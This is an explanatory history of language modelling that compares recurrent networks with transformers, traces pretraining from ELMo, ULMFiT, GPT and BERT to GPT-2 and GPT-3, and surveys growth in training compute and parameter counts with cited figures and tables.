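*h*(new) = *a* × *h*(old) + *b*

Here *a* and *b* may depend on the current word but not on the old state. Two such updates in a row are equivalent to one update of the same form, with multiplier *a*₂*a*₁ and added term *a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and keep going until it has covered 1,024 steps in ten rounds.

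The xLSTM is a descendant of the LSTM, and its parallel version uses an update of this type, with a grid of numbers as its memory. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest run used about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. Beck and colleagues suggest that this is because its recurrent step takes less compute than attention, which allows a larger network for the same total compute. Their main runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, long enough for attention to add substantially to the compute required. They also developed the xLSTM, and they measured only loss, not performance on tasks.

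The xLSTM result leaves open whether the original kind of recurrence could have competed. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested this more directly in *ParaRNN*. They kept the nonlinear update but changed how the computer calculates it. Their program guesses all the states of a passage at once, approximates the update around that guess with a linear one, solves the linear version in parallel, and uses the solution as the next guess. Three rounds of this were enough, and the method was up to 665 times faster than computing the states one at a time.

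Researchers used a method for training nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel to train models of about 7 billion parameters. An LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 (lower is better), against 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2, a network with a linear update. To reduce the computation required, the researchers simplified the LSTM so that its cells no longer influence one another within the recurrent step. They also gave it some components from Mamba that the transformer lacked. The model therefore differed somewhat from a 2016 LSTM, but the result shows that a nonlinear recurrent network can compete on loss once it can train in parallel.

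*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) held more of the design constant, training each network on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the part that carries information between positions. The GRU in the table is a simpler relative of the LSTM. The larger models are mixtures of experts that use 1.1 billion of their 7 billion parameters for each token.

| Network | Perplexity, 410 million | Average task score | Perplexity, 7 billion | Average task score |
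|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 33.7 | 48.9% | 17.7 | 60.6% |
| GRU | 25.8 | 53.7% | 14.8 | 64.4% |
| Transformer | 23.3 | 52.9% | 14.9 | 61.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 22.9 | 54.3% | 13.7 | 65.2% |
| M²RNN | 22.9 | 54.2% | 13.8 | 65.2% |

Mishra and colleagues write that LSTMs and GRUs do significantly worse than transformers at language modelling, but in their table the GRU does worse than the transformer at the smaller size and slightly better at the larger one. The transformer was only a baseline in a paper about a rival design, so small differences deserve little weight. The simple recurrent network, which has no gates, does far worse than the transformer at both sizes.

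### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

A recurrent network can have a good average loss and still be poor at recalling specific details from earlier in a text. It has to fit the whole text into its state, where later material can overwrite earlier material. A transformer instead keeps the keys and values of every earlier token and can attend to any of them.

An attention layer can store far more than a recurrent layer. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that one attention layer of a modern transformer holds 67 million numbers after about 32,000 tokens, while one of their recurrent layers holds 0.55 million however long the text is. Each LSTM layer in Google's best network of 2016 had only 8,192 cells, and adding more took a lot of computation.

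Recurrent networks are worse than transformers at finding a particular fact in a long text. On realistic tests of this ability, the older type of recurrent network in Mishra and colleagues' experiments scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and a similar linear network. They attribute the gap to the older network's small state, not its nonlinear update. Linear networks of this kind still trail transformers.

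But recurrent networks can also compute some things that transformers cannot. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track an arbitrarily long series of swaps among five objects unless it writes out intermediate steps. A nonlinear recurrent network can, because it updates its record of the objects' order after every swap. In the Apple experiments, a single LSTM layer learned to tell perfectly whether a count was odd or even, while a single attention layer did little better than chance.

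Many recent models combine attention and recurrence. Merrill and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent ones. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, after training on 49% fewer tokens. On a test of recall over 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and the original scored 70.9 when both used the same method of extending the context. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists several large models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K3, that keep a minority of full attention layers. The attention-free models it discusses all have fewer than 15 billion parameters.

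### Would recurrent networks have got there with the same money?

The best argument that recurrent networks would have scaled as well starts from recent results. At 7 billion parameters, recurrent networks, including those with the old nonlinear update, match or beat transformers on loss. The method of merging linear steps in parallel dates from the 1980s, so a field without transformers could have adopted it. Recurrent networks can also use worked examples in a prompt. When Danieli and colleagues increased the number of examples from 3 to 25 on a set of school science questions, their LSTM and their transformer both gained 0.9 percentage points. The gain is small and comes from one test, but it gives no sign that few-shot prompting needs attention.

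But those networks were not available in 2018. The LSTMs researchers had made poor use of long passages, and in the speech experiments they gained less from each increase in compute. Adding more chips would not have solved their speed problem either. A recurrent network can use many processors at once only by reading many texts in parallel, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their largest models would gain little from processing more than one or two million tokens per update. With passages of 1,024 tokens, that is one or two thousand texts. A transformer layer can process every position in those texts at the same time, but an LSTM layer can process only one position per text at a time, or about a thousandth as many. The estimate comes from transformers, so the exact limit for LSTMs may differ.

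Limited memory also counts against recurrent networks. GPT-3 became known for picking up a task from examples in its prompt, and a model that loses details from earlier in the text is unlikely to do that reliably. Equal loss at 7 billion parameters is not enough evidence to tell whether a purely recurrent model would have matched GPT-3 at 175 billion.

An LSTM trained on GPT-3's budget would probably have been fluent, but with a clearly higher loss and a weaker grasp of long prompts. Much of that gap came from recurrent designs that trained too slowly on parallel chips, a problem that later work has largely solved. Exact recall over long texts remains difficult even for recurrent networks that train quickly, because they have to store what they have read in a fixed-size state. Without the transformer, language models would probably have kept improving with scale, but more slowly, until someone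 redesigned recurrence or found another way to connect distant words.

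## Pretraining on web text, from ELMo to GPT-3

The transformer made large language models practical to train, but in 2017 few people had a use for one. Researchers usually designed a separate network for each task, such as answering questions or telling whether one sentence contradicts another, and trained it on hand-labelled examples. By 2020 a user could give a single general model a few examples of such a task and often get a correct answer to the next one. This change came from pretraining, in which researchers first train a network to predict a large body of unlabelled text and then apply it to a task.

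Six systems mark the main steps. The parameter counts for ELMo and ULMFiT cover only the recurrent layers and are calculated from the layer sizes.

| System | Year | Parameters | Training text | What a new task required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 2018 | about 75 million | 0.8 billion words of news | A separate network and labelled examples |
| ULMFiT | 2018 | 20 to 30 million | 0.1 billion words of Wikipedia | Further training on labelled examples |
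| GPT | 2018 | 117 million | 7,000 books, about 5 GB | Further training on labelled examples |
| BERT | 2018 | 340 million | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | Further training on labelled examples |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages, 40 GB | A suitable prompt, with mostly weak results |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly web pages | A prompt with some worked examples |

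### The shortage of labelled examples

GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, shows how uneven the supply of labelled data was. Its largest entailment task, where a program judges whether one sentence follows from another, came with 392,000 labelled pairs, while a smaller task of the same kind had 2,500. A network with millions of parameters can memorise 2,500 examples, and getting more means paying people to write them. Labels also carry over poorly between tasks, since entailment data contains no examples of translation or summarisation.

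Plain text is abundant and needs no labelling. A collection of 800 million words supplies roughly 800 million training examples. In its 2018 post on GPT, OpenAI gave this as a reason to expect the method to scale well, since computing power and raw text were both becoming more available.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, made a related argument about tasks, treating each one as a single training example. Learning methods of the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise, so a system that could handle any task would presumably have to train on about that many tasks. The two most ambitious attempts to train one network on many tasks had used 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. Nobody was likely to build a thousand by hand, but web pages already contained translations, summaries and answered questions that people had written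 for their own purposes.

### ELMo and ULMFiT

Before ELMo, most systems took each word's vector from a fixed table, so "bank" had the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan". Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, made the vector depend on the sentence. They trained a two-layer LSTM to predict words from left to right and another to predict them from right to left, both on the One Billion Word benchmark. Then they froze the language model and gave the task's own network a mix of its internal values at each word:

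ELMo vector = *γ* × (*s*₀*h*₀ + *s*₁*h*₁ + *s*₂*h*₂)

Here *h*₀ is a vector built from the word's spelling, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the states of the two LSTM layers, each combining the forward and backward directions. The task's network learns the weights *s* and the overall scale *γ*. Separate weights were useful because the lower layer held more information about grammar and the upper one more about word meaning.

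ELMo set new records on all six tasks in the paper. On SQuAD, a set of about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, it raised a system's F1 score from 81.1 to 85.8, passing the previous single-model best of 84.4. F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. An earlier rival method took its word vectors from a translation network, which can learn only from text that exists in two languages. That method had improved a SQuAD system by only 1.8 points.

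ELMo's language model predicted text less well than Google's best LSTM of 2016. Peters and colleagues had halved the layer dimensions of Google's model to save computation, and their perplexity was 39.7, compared with Google's 30.0. ELMo's improvement on tasks came from using a language model in a new way.

ELMo's users still had to build a network for each task. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, avoided this by training the language model itself further on the task, which is known as fine-tuning. A 2015 attempt had needed millions of documents from the task's own field to do well. Howard and Ruder blamed the training technique, because careless fine-tuning on a small dataset quickly erases what the network learned before. Their method, ULMFiT, has three stages:

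1. Train a three-layer LSTM to predict the text of WikiText-103.
2. Continue the same prediction training on text from the task, such as film reviews, without using any labels.
3. Add a small classifier and train on the labelled examples, starting with the top layer and releasing one further layer at a time.

The lower layers also change more slowly than the upper ones, with a step size 2.6 times smaller at each layer down. On IMDb film reviews, ULMFiT's error rate was 4.6%, compared with 5.9% for the best earlier systems. With 100 labelled reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When the second stage could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it did as well as one trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews.

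### GPT

In June 2018 OpenAI combined fine-tuning with the transformer in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer model, later known as GPT, on BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished novels and other books. BooksCorpus holds about as much text as the shuffled news sentences used to train ELMo, but it has continuous passages that run for pages, so the model could learn to use what came earlier.

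The team rewrote each task as a single stretch of text to avoid building a new network for every task. For entailment, they joined the two sentences with a separator. For a multiple-choice question, they put the passage, the question and one answer together, ran the model once for each answer, and compared the results. The only new parameters were a final layer and the vectors for the separators.

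GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. It scored 72.8 on GLUE, where the previous best was 68.9, and raised the best accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story from 77.6% to 86.5%. It did worse than earlier systems on an entailment task that had only 2,500 examples.

The team also tested how much each ingredient mattered by removing it and fine-tuning again:

| Version | Average score on eight tasks |
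|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer | 74.7 |
| Pretrained LSTM | 69.1 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 59.9 |

In this comparison, pretraining added 14.8 points, and using a transformer instead of an LSTM added 5.6. The LSTM had a single layer of 2,048 units, and a larger one might have scored closer to the transformer. Even so, the transformer without pretraining scored 9.2 points lower than the LSTM with it.

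GPT also did not owe its results to a jump in computing power. OpenAI trained it for a month on eight GPUs and put the total at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or about 8.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Google's best LSTM of 2016 had taken 6 × 10¹⁹ by a rough estimate. Because it had used only one machine and a few thousand books, OpenAI saw "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data.

With 117 million parameters, GPT could also do parts of several tasks without any fine-tuning, an early sign of what came next. To classify a film review, the team added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". This was right about 80% of the time, similar to classic systems trained for the purpose. On several tasks, such scores rose steadily during pretraining, while networks with random parameters did no better than chance. On exam questions,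 the method still lost to a simple program that matched words.

### BERT

GPT reads from left to right, so its representation of a word cannot include anything that comes after it. This is necessary for writing text but a handicap for analysing a complete sentence. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) therefore trained their model, BERT, to fill in hidden words in a passage using the words on both sides. In "The ___ has boiled", a left-to-right model can use only "The" to predict the missing word, whereas BERT can also use "has boiled".

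BERT's training procedure selected 15% of the tokens for the model to predict. It replaced 80% of these with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. Using the marker every time would have left the model poorly prepared for later tasks, where the marker never appeared. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document.

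Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on BooksCorpus and the running text of English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words in total. The larger version scored 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for GPT. They also trained a version with 110 million parameters to match GPT's size. On an average of eight GLUE tasks, GPT scored 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger one 82.1. Training the model to fill in blanks and using four times as many words together added 4.5 points, and tripling the parameters added another 2.5. These results don't show how much of the 4.5 points came from each of the first two changes.

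BERT was the stronger system for anyone with labelled data, and fine-tuning it on any task in the BERT paper took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. But BERT does not predict the next token, so it cannot easily continue a text, and a user cannot give it a task by writing the start of a text for it to finish. OpenAI kept to next-token prediction, although the GPT-2 paper said it was unclear whether more data and parameters would make up for BERT's advantage.

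### GPT-2 and WebText

For GPT-2, OpenAI wanted text that demonstrated as many tasks as possible. Books and news articles cover a limited range. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was far larger than any existing training set, but much of it was unintelligible. Another group had kept only the Common Crawl pages most similar to the test they were working on. OpenAI's researchers did not want to choose the tasks in advance, so they used readers' votes on Reddit, a discussion site, to select pages.

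To build WebText, OpenAI collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least three karma, the site's measure of votes from other users. This gave 45 million links. Extracting the text and removing duplicates left just over 8 million documents, or 40 GB. OpenAI also removed Wikipedia pages, because many tests are based on them. WebText has no labels, but it still reflects human judgement, because millions of votes by Reddit users helped select its pages.

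*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* explains why prediction alone could teach tasks. A system trained for one task estimates the probability of an output given an input. A general system has to estimate

*p*(output | input, task)

and text can express all three. WebText includes sentences in which an English writer quotes a French phrase and then translates it. To predict the words after "which translates as", a model has to translate. The loss on those words is part of the total loss, so a model with the lowest possible total loss would also be as good as possible at translating them. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that this is a statement about a perfect model. In their early experiments, learning tasks this way worked but was much slower than learning from labelled data.

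OpenAI tested GPT-2 without any fine-tuning. It set records on seven of eight language modelling datasets, including LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2's accuracy there was 63.2%, up from a previous best of 59.2%. On CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage, it reached an F1 score of 55, compared with 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers.

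GPT-2 did poorly at summarization and translation. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read), which Reddit users often write before a summary, to the end of a news article. GPT-2's summaries scored 21.4, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the cue the score fell to 15.0, so the model did respond to it. Translating from French to English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU points, compared with 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. But the researchers had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training data, which left only 10 MB of French.

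### GPT-2 still underfitted its data

Large LSTMs overfitted Penn Treebank, meaning they did much better on their training text than on new text. The GPT-2 researchers concluded that even their largest model still underfitted WebText, its training dataset. GPT-2 performed similarly on the pages it had trained on and on pages held back for testing, and both results improved with model size. Its perplexity on the held-back pages kept improving with more training.

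They had trained four sizes on the same text. The smallest is equivalent to the original GPT.

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 37.5 | 5.23 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 26.4 | 4.72 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 22.1 | 4.46 |
| 1.5 billion | 63.2% | 17.5 | 4.13 |

Underfitting meant that a bigger model or a longer training run would predict the 40 GB of text in WebText better, even with no new data or ideas. A laboratory that could afford more chips could therefore get better results.

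Underfitting is not direct evidence about performance on tasks, however. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post announcing GPT-2, OpenAI predicted that task scores would also rise with more compute and data, reasoning that the tasks are part of predicting text. There was still little evidence for this. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-2 answered only 4.1% correctly, though that was 5.3 times as many as the smallest model.

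### Filtering Common Crawl for GPT-3

WebText was too small for a model a hundred times larger, so OpenAI returned to Common Crawl and cleaned it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes how the team kept pages that resembled a set of high-quality reference texts, removed near-duplicate documents, and added a larger version of WebText, two sets of books from the internet, and English Wikipedia. The filtering cut the Common Crawl text from 45 TB to 570 GB.

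The team then weighted the sources by quality instead of size:

| Source | Tokens | Share of all tokens | Share of training | Passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

A page from WebText2 was therefore about seven times as likely to appear in training as a page of the same length from Common Crawl. The published figures for WebText2 are slightly inconsistent, since 22% of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes through the dataset. The team accepted the risk of some overfitting from repeating the best sources in return for better text. The gap between performance on training text and on new text stayed small even for the largest model, and training ended before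 the model had seen half of the filtered Common Crawl.

GPT-3 mostly used GPT-2's design on a larger scale. It had 96 layers instead of 48 and could take in 2,048 tokens at once instead of 1,024. In some layers, each token attended only to part of the text, which saves computation. OpenAI trained eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each.

Such a large corpus created a new problem, because many of the tests used to score models are on the web. The team tried to remove the overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, for each test, they flagged every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored GPT-3 on the rest. They flagged over half the questions in a quarter of the tests, yet most scores barely changed. They marked two tests as doubtful. On one, which asks about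 everyday physical situations, GPT-3 scored three points lower without the flagged questions.

### How a few-shot prompt works

A few-shot prompt is a text that contains some worked examples of a task and then an unfinished one. OpenAI's team usually used between 10 and 100 examples. The short prompt below uses invented sentences in the format they chose for LAMBADA:

> She filled the kettle and waited for it to \_\_\_. → boil
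> He opened his umbrella because of the \_\_\_. → rain
> The baker took the loaves out of the \_\_\_. →

The model calculates probabilities for the next token, as it does with any other text. At the last arrow, attention can draw on the two earlier arrows, the words that followed them, and the unfinished sentence about the baker. "Oven" fits both the sentence and the pattern of one word after each arrow, so it gets a high probability. The model's parameters don't change, so if the user deletes the examples, their effect disappears.

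LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, but without examples in the prompt, nothing indicates that the next word must end the sentence. "The baker took the loaves out of the" could also continue with "hot" or "old". Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were reasonable continuations that did not end the sentence, and OpenAI raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2% by adding a filter to rule out such words. Several examples in the prompt made the filter unnecessary for GPT-3, which scored 86.4% with them, compared with 76.2% with no examples and 72.5% with one.

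Training a model to predict text can reward it for picking up a task from examples, because ordinary documents often repeat a task. A page may contain fifty words with their translations, or a quiz with its answers. A model that uses the first nine items to work out what kind of item comes tenth will predict the page better. OpenAI's team called this ability in-context learning, but left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training.

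OpenAI also tested GPT-3 on made-up words. After reading that to "screeg" something means to swing a sword at it, the model wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed at each other". It could only have got the meaning from the prompt. But dictionaries and textbooks very often follow a definition with an example sentence, so the model may have recognised the task and learned only the word. OpenAI published five such completions, all at least plausible, which are too few to measure how well the model does this.

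### GPT-3 compared with GPT-2 and fine-tuned models

GPT-3's best-known result was that, on some tests, a prompt could replace a labelled training set. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 71.2% right with examples in the prompt. The best fine-tuned system got 68.0%, even though it could look up passages in 21 million documents and GPT-3 had only its parameters. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0 after training on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

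The improvement over GPT-2 was large on every test that both papers report in a similar form:

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 45.6 |

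The GPT-2 figures for translation and Natural Questions come from prompts with example pairs, so they are best compared with the fourth column. Part of the gain in translation must be due to the data, because OpenAI had filtered other languages out of WebText, whereas 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text were not English. The team doubted that 35.0 was the best existing score for French to English.

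GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the original GPT from 2018, but it did not always score higher. On the story-ending test, GPT-3 scored 87.7% with a prompt, and the 2018 model had scored 86.5% after fine-tuning. On reading questions from high school English exams, GPT-3 scored 46.8% and the 2018 model 57.4%. GPT-3 was also no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Anyone with one fixed task and enough labelled data was still better off fine-tuning a smaller model. GPT-3's advantage was that it could attempt all these tasks, and others that nobody had collected data for, without further training.

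GPT-3 could also write news articles that people could barely tell from real ones. In OpenAI's test, people were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### New ideas and larger versions

The four systems of 2018 introduced most of the new ideas. ELMo made a word's vector depend on its context, ULMFiT made fine-tuning reliable, GPT wrote many tasks as plain text so that one transformer could handle them, and BERT replaced next-word prediction with filling in blanks. None of them depended on exceptional size, and ELMo's language model was smaller than one Google had trained two years earlier.

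GPT-2 and GPT-3 were mainly larger versions of GPT. OpenAI called GPT-2 a "direct scale-up" of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data, and the GPT-3 team described their approach as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2's. The new work was collecting and filtering the text and testing what a model could do without task-specific training.

Two reports from 2021 differ on how much GPT-3 changed from GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, calls GPT-2 "functionally similar" to GPT-3, and participants found it remarkable that new abilities had come merely from scaling. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, says the ability to do tasks from few or no examples was "mostly absent" in GPT-2. The models were similar in design but differed in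 their scores on such tasks.

Few-shot prompting also had precedents before 2020. In 2019, OpenAI put pairs of English and French sentences in GPT-2's prompt to get it to translate. In 2018, it tested GPT on sentiment by adding "very" to the end of a sentence and checking whether "positive" or "negative" was the likelier next word. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, was the first to study few-shot prompting systematically across many tasks and model sizes. The benefit from examples generally grew with model size. Better data cannot explain the differences between the paper's eight models, because all were trained on the same mix of text.

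But larger models did not always score higher. On LAMBADA, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, given several examples in its prompt, beat Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, which had set the previous record without such a prompt. The smaller model's training text may have helped, but much of its lead probably came from the prompt, whose fill-in-the-blank format removed an ambiguity that had lowered every earlier score on the test. Models from 2019 might therefore have shown some of the abilities that seemed new in 2020 if anyone had given them enough examples.

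## The growth of training compute and model size

OpenAI built GPT-3 mainly by enlarging GPT-2. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2 and took about 160 times as much computation to train. Parameter counts and training compute both grew fast between 2015 and 2022. Growth in parameter counts sped up abruptly around 2018, whereas training compute for language models had already been growing severalfold a year since about 2010.

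### Model size before and after 2018

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) collects the parameter counts of 238 notable machine learning systems from the 1950s to 2022. A system qualified if it had over 1,000 citations, recognised historical importance, a record score on a relevant benchmark, or an important use such as running a search engine. The paper fits straight lines to the logarithm of the parameter count over time.

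Before 2018, the typical parameter count grew by about 25% a year (0.1 orders of magnitude). From 2018 to 2022, it grew roughly eightfold a year (0.9 orders of magnitude), which cut the time needed for a tenfold increase from ten years to a little over one.

Both rates cover all the systems in the collection. Before 2018, language models, vision systems and game-playing programs all grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. After that, language models were among the fastest-growing systems, while vision models grew more slowly. Language models grew by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018, and by another five in the next four years.

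The break in 2018 is clear, but the growth rate after it is uncertain. The fitted line explains only 31% of the variation in those years, and the largest parameter counts come from mixtures of experts, which are hard to compare with other models. Villalobos and colleagues suspect that the fitted rate of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year combines two different developments. Models below 20 billion parameters grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, while a separate group of models above 70 billion appeared in 2020 and showed no growth trend after that. They warn that dividing so few systems by both date and size could mistake noise for a pattern.

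### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Between 2020 and 2022, research groups published many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and quite a few with more than 70 billion, but hardly any in between. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, Villalobos and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of steady exponential growth with random scatter. For all systems, the probability of such a wide gap was about 1 in 100,000. For the 71 language models alone, it was 1 in 50, which is much weaker evidence against chance.

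They think competition with GPT-3 is the best-supported explanation for the gap in model sizes. GPT-3 was ten times the size of the largest earlier language model, excluding mixtures of experts and models built around large tables. To set a record in generating English or Chinese text, researchers then had to build a bigger model or find a better method. Groups working on Arabic or Japanese, or on new training techniques, could still use small models. But Word2Vec, a 2013 system for producing word vectors, was also about ten times larger than its predecessors, and no gap followed it. One difference is that GPT-3 cost far more to train than earlier models.

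The AI company Anthropic had trained a model within the gap, with 52 billion parameters, but it was not notable enough to be included in the collection. The gap narrowed in 2022, when DeepMind released Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and the research collective EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion.

### Training compute since 2010

The best-known early study of training compute, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018), estimated the number of operations used to train well-known AI systems. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute grew 300,000-fold in about five years, from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold.

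Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the analysis with 123 systems and found a longer doubling time of about six months since 2010. They think the 2018 estimate of growth was too high because it mixed ordinary research with a few exceptionally expensive company projects, though they are not confident that the two form separate trends. For 36 language systems, they found a doubling time of 4.8 months, or growth of about 5.7 times a year. That trend was fairly consistent from 2009 to 2022, with no obvious break in 2018.

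The table shows some of the language systems in the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI.

| Date | System | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Recurrent language model (Johns Hopkins) | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| September 2014 | LSTM translator (Google) | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| September 2016 | Google's production translator | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| October 2018 | BERT | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
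| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| October 2019 | T5 (Google) | 3.3 × 10²² |
| January 2020 | Meena, a chatbot (Google) | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 stands out less in training compute than in parameter count. It had ten times as many parameters as Microsoft's Turing-NLG from three months earlier, but it used less than three times as much compute as Meena. Training a smaller model for longer can make up much of the difference in compute. Growth in compute slowed after GPT-3, from about 160-fold in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3 to eightfold in the two years between GPT-3 and PaLM.

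In a May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found the same slowdown. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, but growth among the ten largest slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020. The date of the slowdown is uncertain by more than a year in either direction. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

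All these figures are estimates, and some are poor. OpenAI's figure for the original GPT, 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, is more than four times Epoch AI's. For AlphaGo Zero, the estimates differ by a factor of about 230. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰. Errors like these may invalidate a comparison between two systems, though they can have little effect on a trend fitted to dozens.

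### From 32 GPUs to GPT-3

Google's LSTM of 2016 makes a useful starting point because Jozefowicz and colleagues reported both its hardware and its training time, 32 Nvidia K40 GPUs for three weeks. Amodei and Hernandez put the speed of a K40 at 4.2 trillion operations a second, so the most the 32 chips could have done is

32 × (4.2 × 10¹²) × 21 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

Because no training run keeps its chips busy all the time, Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed that GPUs reach a third of their rated speed, which gives about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3, which came just over four years later, used 3.1 × 10²³, at least 1,300 times as much and more likely about 4,000 times. The lower figure means compute doubled every 4.9 months, and the higher one every 4.3 months. Both rates are close to the long-run trend that Sevilla and colleagues found for language systems.

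Faster chips account for part of the increase. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 GPUs, which do about 15.7 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 3.7 times as many as a K40. The V100 also has circuits for multiplying 16-bit numbers, which raise its rated speed to about 125 trillion operations a second, about 30 times that of the K40. To use these circuits, researchers train in mixed precision, where the chip does most multiplications with 16-bit numbers and the software keeps a 32-bit copy of every parameter so that rounding doesn't erase very small corrections.

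The rest of the increase came from using more chips or running them for longer. If GPT-3's V100s ran in mixed precision at a third of their rated speed, training took about 87,000 chip-days, 130 times the LSTM's 672. The factor would be larger if the chips ran slower than that. OpenAI did not say in the GPT-3 paper how many chips it used or for how long. A thousand chips would have taken 87 days, and 4,000 would have taken 22, about as long as the LSTM took.

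Epoch AI finds that for the largest AI models as a group, the number of chips used in training has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year since 2018, the length of training runs by 1.53 and the speed of the hardware by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the remaining quarter. Better use of each chip added perhaps another 10% a year, but only 22 models have usable data on this.

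Longer training runs cannot keep adding to compute growth indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that a run of more than about nine months makes no economic sense, because a developer who started later, with better chips and methods, would get a better model for the same money.

### Training one model on many chips

Adding chips helps only if the software can use them effectively. In 2016, Jozefowicz and colleagues used data parallelism across 32 GPUs. Each GPU trained its own copy of the network on different text and sent in its corrections without waiting for the others. Amodei and Hernandez write that this approach had diminishing returns, which limited the value of larger runs between 2014 and 2016. Larger batches of text and faster connections between chips then raised the limit.

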